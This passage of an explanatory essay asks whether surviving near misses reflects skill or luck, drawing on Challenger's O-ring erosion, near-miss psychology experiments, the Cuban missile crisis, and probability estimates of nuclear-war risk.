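The shuttle's own flights also gave warnings, since gas had eroded the rings or leaked past them on several flights. In one case the erosion was a third as deep as the cut that had made a ring fail in a test, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The bridge is still standing, but nobody designed the beam to crack, so the engineers no longer know how much load it can take. He also compared relying on the earlier flights to playing Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little reason to feel safe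 about the next.

The details could even have shown when the danger was greatest. According to the inquiry, the rings suffered heat damage on seven of the 24 earlier flights. Four of the 24 launched with the joints at 17°C or colder, and all four had damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer flights. If temperature had made no difference, all four cold flights would have been among the seven damaged ones by chance only about once in 300 times. The night before *Challenger* launched with its joints near freezing, engineers and managers discussed the cold but mainly compared the damaged flights with one another, which hid the pattern.

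Feynman accepted that a shuttle could keep flying with some faults. Its main engines had failed seriously about sixteen times in 250,000 seconds of running, mostly on test stands. Thirteen failures came in the first half of that time and three in the second, because engineers had studied each one and fixed many of the causes. This is evidence that they could learn from failures. An anomaly becomes reassuring when people understand it well enough to know how bad it could get, but nobody understood the erosion of the O-rings.

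Shuttle flights resumed in 1988, and the next 87 returned safely. The online magazine Big Think asks whether this run reflected better management or luck. If the risk had remained at 1 in 100 per flight, a run that long would still have happened about 42% of the time. On the second of those flights, debris damaged more than 700 of the tiles that protected *Atlantis* from the heat of re-entry. One tile came off, but it happened to be over a thick metal plate, which probably saved the crew. In 2003 a piece of foam made a hole in *Columbia*'s wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its way down. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to regard these strikes as a maintenance problem.

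### The same decisions, three ratings

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested whether people generally confuse near misses with successes. Their participants included students, NASA employees and contractors. Each read about a space mission project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure, and then rated the manager.

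Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but significantly differently after a failure. Only chance separated the near miss from the failure, so people judging the decisions should have rated those two cases similarly, but participants seem to have judged the result. A manager who gets away with a bad decision may therefore be promoted and make the same decision again.

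In a further experiment, Dillon and Tinsley had students operate a simulated Mars rover and decide whether to drive through a storm. They told only one group about earlier near misses. According to a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article they wrote with Peter Madsen, the students knew that a severe storm was very likely and that driving through it carried a 40% risk of wrecking the wheels. Three quarters of those who had learned that the rover had come through earlier storms drove on, compared with 13% of the other group.

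Dillon and Tinsley found that near misses made people feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the risk. Surviving several storms is normally some evidence that storms are less dangerous than expected, so the students who drove on might have been justified if they had lowered their estimate. But both groups still put the risk at 40%. If they believed that figure, the rover's earlier luck gave them no reason to behave differently.

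Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events*, attributes such choices to base-rate neglect, or giving too little weight to how often something happens in general. Kirshner argues that people do this more when they think concretely, because the details of the case take up their attention. This complicates the advice to study each event in detail, since someone who knows the details of one rover's three safe journeys may forget what usually happens to rovers in storms.

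However, near misses don't always make people complacent. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes research on two hurricanes that threatened South Carolina in 1996. The first, Bertha, hit North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found no evidence that this false alarm made people less willing to leave when Hurricane Fran approached later that summer.

Part of the explanation may be how people interpret near misses. A paper by Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which Bruce Schneier quoted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), found that people took more risks after near misses they saw as disasters that did not occur, and more precautions after those they saw as disasters that almost happened. People can easily see a storm that leaves their house untouched in the first way, and one that drops a tree beside the bedroom in the second. An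 article from AIHA, an American association for workplace health specialists, concludes from this research that people are much more often reassured than made cautious. Most people have never had a serious accident, so their experience suggests that precautions are unnecessary.

### Thirteen days in October

The Cuban missile crisis is the best-documented near miss with a disaster that could have ended a civilisation. In October 1962, American spy planes photographed sites in Cuba where Soviet forces were installing nuclear missiles. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. After thirteen days, Khrushchev agreed.

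The evidence for skilled management is substantial. Many of Kennedy's advisers first wanted to bomb the sites, but he deliberated for six days and chose a blockade, which gave Khrushchev time to back down. On 27 October a Soviet missile crew shot down an American plane over Cuba and killed the pilot. Kennedy's advisers had agreed beforehand to destroy the missile battery if this happened, but he did not order the strike. That evening he secretly offered to remove American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev was also careful, keeping most of his ships away from the blockade and telling his commander in Cuba not to use nuclear weapons without permission from Moscow.

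Other events that day were outside either leader's control. Soviet officers in Cuba had shot down the plane without asking Moscow. Another American plane got lost near the North Pole and strayed over Siberia, and both sides sent up fighters. In the Atlantic, American ships dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. A crew member later said that the captain ordered the torpedo made ready and that another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped calm him. Arkhipov was chief of staff for a group of four submarines and happened to be travelling on that one.

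In *Armed Forces Journal*, US Navy lieutenant Joseph Hatfield describes how two defence secretaries drew opposite conclusions. Robert McNamara, who served under Kennedy, said both sides had "lucked out". Donald Rumsfeld, who served under later presidents, credited the West's success in the Cold War to courage and resolve. Hatfield concludes that luck helped decide how the missile crisis ended.

Kennedy's own estimate complicates the case for skill. In *The Danger of False Peril*, Stigler (2016) notes that during the crisis Kennedy put the chance of war "between one in three and even", and finds it sobering that a leader would choose a confrontation at such odds. If the estimate was right, Kennedy may have been very good at escaping a danger he had helped create. A full assessment of his skill would have to include his decision to take the risk.

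In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that research on nuclear weapons has not accounted for luck, although political and military leaders have long acknowledged its role. He counts a case as luck when something other than the system of control prevented an unwanted nuclear explosion. By this definition, the Soviet navy was lucky that Arkhipov stayed calm, however wise he was to do so, because no procedure ensured that he would be on board. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), Pelopidas warns that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is dangerous, and that it may grow as the last senior witnesses of the crisis die.

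*Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a report co-written by Pelopidas for the British research institute Chatham House, made a similar argument. It examined thirteen cases of near nuclear use and concluded that the world had been lucky. On several occasions individuals had prevented disaster, often by ignoring protocol or political guidance.

In *“On the brink”—really?*, Bruno Tertrais (2017) replied that these dangers are exaggerated. He examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and judged that they ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". He found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been careful. When officers check a false alarm and dismiss it within minutes, the system is working as intended.

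People can accept the same facts about an incident and still disagree about how close it came to all-out war, because such a war requires several steps. Suppose there was a one in five chance that the submarine would fire its torpedo, a one in two chance that the United States would then use a nuclear weapon, and a one in two chance that the fighting would then grow into all-out war. The overall chance of all-out war would be 5%. Someone who focuses on the torpedo will call that a close call, while someone who focuses on the 95% chance of avoiding all-out war will say the danger was distant. But 5% is still very high for a danger that could kill hundreds of millions of people.

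### Which close calls count?

If k near misses have all ended safely, Laplace's rule gives a (k+1)/(k+2) chance that the next one will too. But k is hard to determine, because there is no natural point at which an incident becomes a near miss. The cryptographer Martin Hellman, who studies the risk of nuclear war, points out that a cooling pump in a power station is usually either working or broken, whereas crises vary continuously in how dangerous they are.

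The count also affects how often we should expect such events. Multiplying their yearly frequency by the chance that the next one ends in disaster gives a rough yearly risk. The table does this for the 81 years since 1945, as if each list were complete.

| Events that count | k | Chance of coming through the next one | Yearly risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Cuban missile crisis | 1 | 67% | 0.4% |
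| The lost plane, the plane shot down and the submarine, counted separately | 3 | 80% | 0.7% |
| Chatham House's cases | 13 | 93% | 1.1% |
| Everything Tertrais examined | 49 | 98% | 1.2% |

A longer list of near misses makes each one look less likely to lead to war, but it also makes near misses look more common. In this calculation the second effect is always slightly larger, so learning of a forgotten near miss should make us a little more worried. The estimated yearly risk can never exceed one in 81, however many near misses historians discover, because none of them led to war.

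Hellman reached a similar figure by estimating the yearly risk of nuclear war only to the nearest power of ten. He thinks 10% is almost certainly too high, because the chance of going 81 years without a nuclear war would then be about one in five thousand. He thinks 0.1% is too low given the crises that have already happened, which leaves about 1%.

The 98% in the last row would be a poor forecast for another Cuban missile crisis because it is calculated as if all 49 events were equally dangerous. Most were probably far less dangerous than the Cuban crisis. Forty-eight dismissed false alarms are good evidence about how officers handle false alarms, but little evidence about what two leaders would do with their forces facing each other at sea.

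If Tertrais is right that hardly any of the events came close to war, k is close to zero, and humanity is like the society that never faced an eruption. This is awkward for optimists, because the record would then be evidence only that people are good at avoiding dangerous situations. That may be the more useful skill, but a new technology could remove it by making such situations harder to avoid.

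### Dean Rusk's letter

Historians and political scientists use process tracing to choose between explanations of a single case. They look within the case for evidence that one explanation predicts and its rivals do not. This does not require a large sample of cases, just as a detective does not need a large sample of murders to solve one.

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four kinds of test in 1997. They differ in how likely a researcher is to find the evidence if the explanation is true and if it is false. The percentages below are illustrative.

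| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if true | If false | Effect of finding it | Effect of not finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 to 1 in favour | 1.5 to 1 against |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 1.9 to 1 in favour | 10 to 1 against |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 15 to 1 in favour | 1.4 to 1 against |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 48 to 1 in favour | 20 to 1 against |

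An explanation must pass a hoop test to survive, but many false explanations pass it too. For a murder suspect, one such test is having been in the city on the day of the murder. A smoking gun in the suspect's hand is strong evidence of guilt, but its absence means little because most murderers are never found holding one.

McNamara's remark about luck is a "straw in the wind", or weak evidence, because a former official might say this because it was true, out of modesty, or to persuade an audience that nuclear weapons are dangerous. The plane shot down over Cuba provides a "hoop test", which a claim must pass to remain plausible. If the two leaders had been in full control, their forces would not have killed anyone without orders. The pilot was killed without orders from either leader, so they were not in full control. This does not rule out the weaker claim that they responded well when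 control slipped.

A letter from Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, comes closer to a smoking gun. Rusk revealed in 1987 that on the evening of 27 October, Kennedy had prepared another way out in case Khrushchev rejected that day's secret offer. Rusk had dictated a statement by telephone to Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official. If Kennedy gave the signal, Cordier was to pass it to the UN secretary-general, who would publicly propose that the Americans remove their missiles from Turkey and the Soviets remove theirs from Cuba. Khrushchev accepted the offer the next day, so Kennedy never used the plan.

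Kennedy may have avoided war that weekend through skill or through luck. On the skill explanation, he had kept a peaceful way out in case Khrushchev refused. On the luck explanation, he had not, and would have attacked if Khrushchev's answer had been different or late. A historian might think these explanations equally likely before reading Rusk's letter. The chance that such a letter would appear might be 30% if the skill explanation is true, since many secret plans leave no trace, and 5% if the luck explanation is true. The letter would then be six times as likely under the skill explanation, which would raise the probability of that explanation from 50% to 86%.

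The result depends on how far the historian trusts Rusk, who was describing a secret conversation 25 years later and had reason to present a president he had served in a good light. If these doubts raise the chance of such a letter under the luck explanation from 5% to 15%, the letter favours skill by only 2 to 1, and the probability of skill rises to 67%. A second letter from Rusk would add little, because the same errors of memory could affect both, but a note written by Cordier in 1962 would add much more.

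The letter also concerns only one of the ways war could have started. Kennedy's plan could not have stopped a torpedo, so a historian can be 86% sure that Kennedy had a way out and still think the world was lucky.

### What the archives leave out

People who know how a crisis ended find it hard to judge how else it might have ended. In a 1975 study by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, participants read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and some were also told how it had supposedly ended. Those participants rated the outcome they were given as more likely than other participants did. A historian who knows that Khrushchev gave in may likewise see his retreat as inevitable and Kennedy's firmness as wise, though the same firmness would look reckless if war had followed. Studying outcomes that nearly happened partly corrects this bias, but a writer can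 imagine almost any disaster. A useful alternative history therefore changes something small that could easily have been different, such as which submarine Arkhipov boarded.

Missing records can hide how dangerous a crisis was and how skillfully leaders resolved it. Soviet forces in Cuba had nearly a hundred short-range nuclear weapons that they could have used against an invasion. McNamara, who had helped plan for one, learned this only at a conference in Havana in 1992. The offer to remove the missiles from Turkey also remained secret for years. In 1989 Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen admitted that he had edited the deal out of *Thirteen Days*, the account of the crisis by the president's brother Robert. While the deal was secret, anyone relying on the published story could easily have concluded that firmness alone had worked. Much less is known about dangerous moments in countries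 that have never opened their nuclear archives, so any list of known close calls is probably incomplete.

Even a correct explanation of one case may not apply to the next. Robert Kennedy thought the government would have chosen a much riskier course in the Cuban missile crisis if it had been forced to decide within a day. If he was right, having time to think helped make the crisis survivable, and a forecaster can check whether a future crisis would allow as much. It also helped that two leaders could settle the matter between them and then order their forces to stand down. If thousands of private groups had possessed the weapons, there would have been no one to make the deal with.
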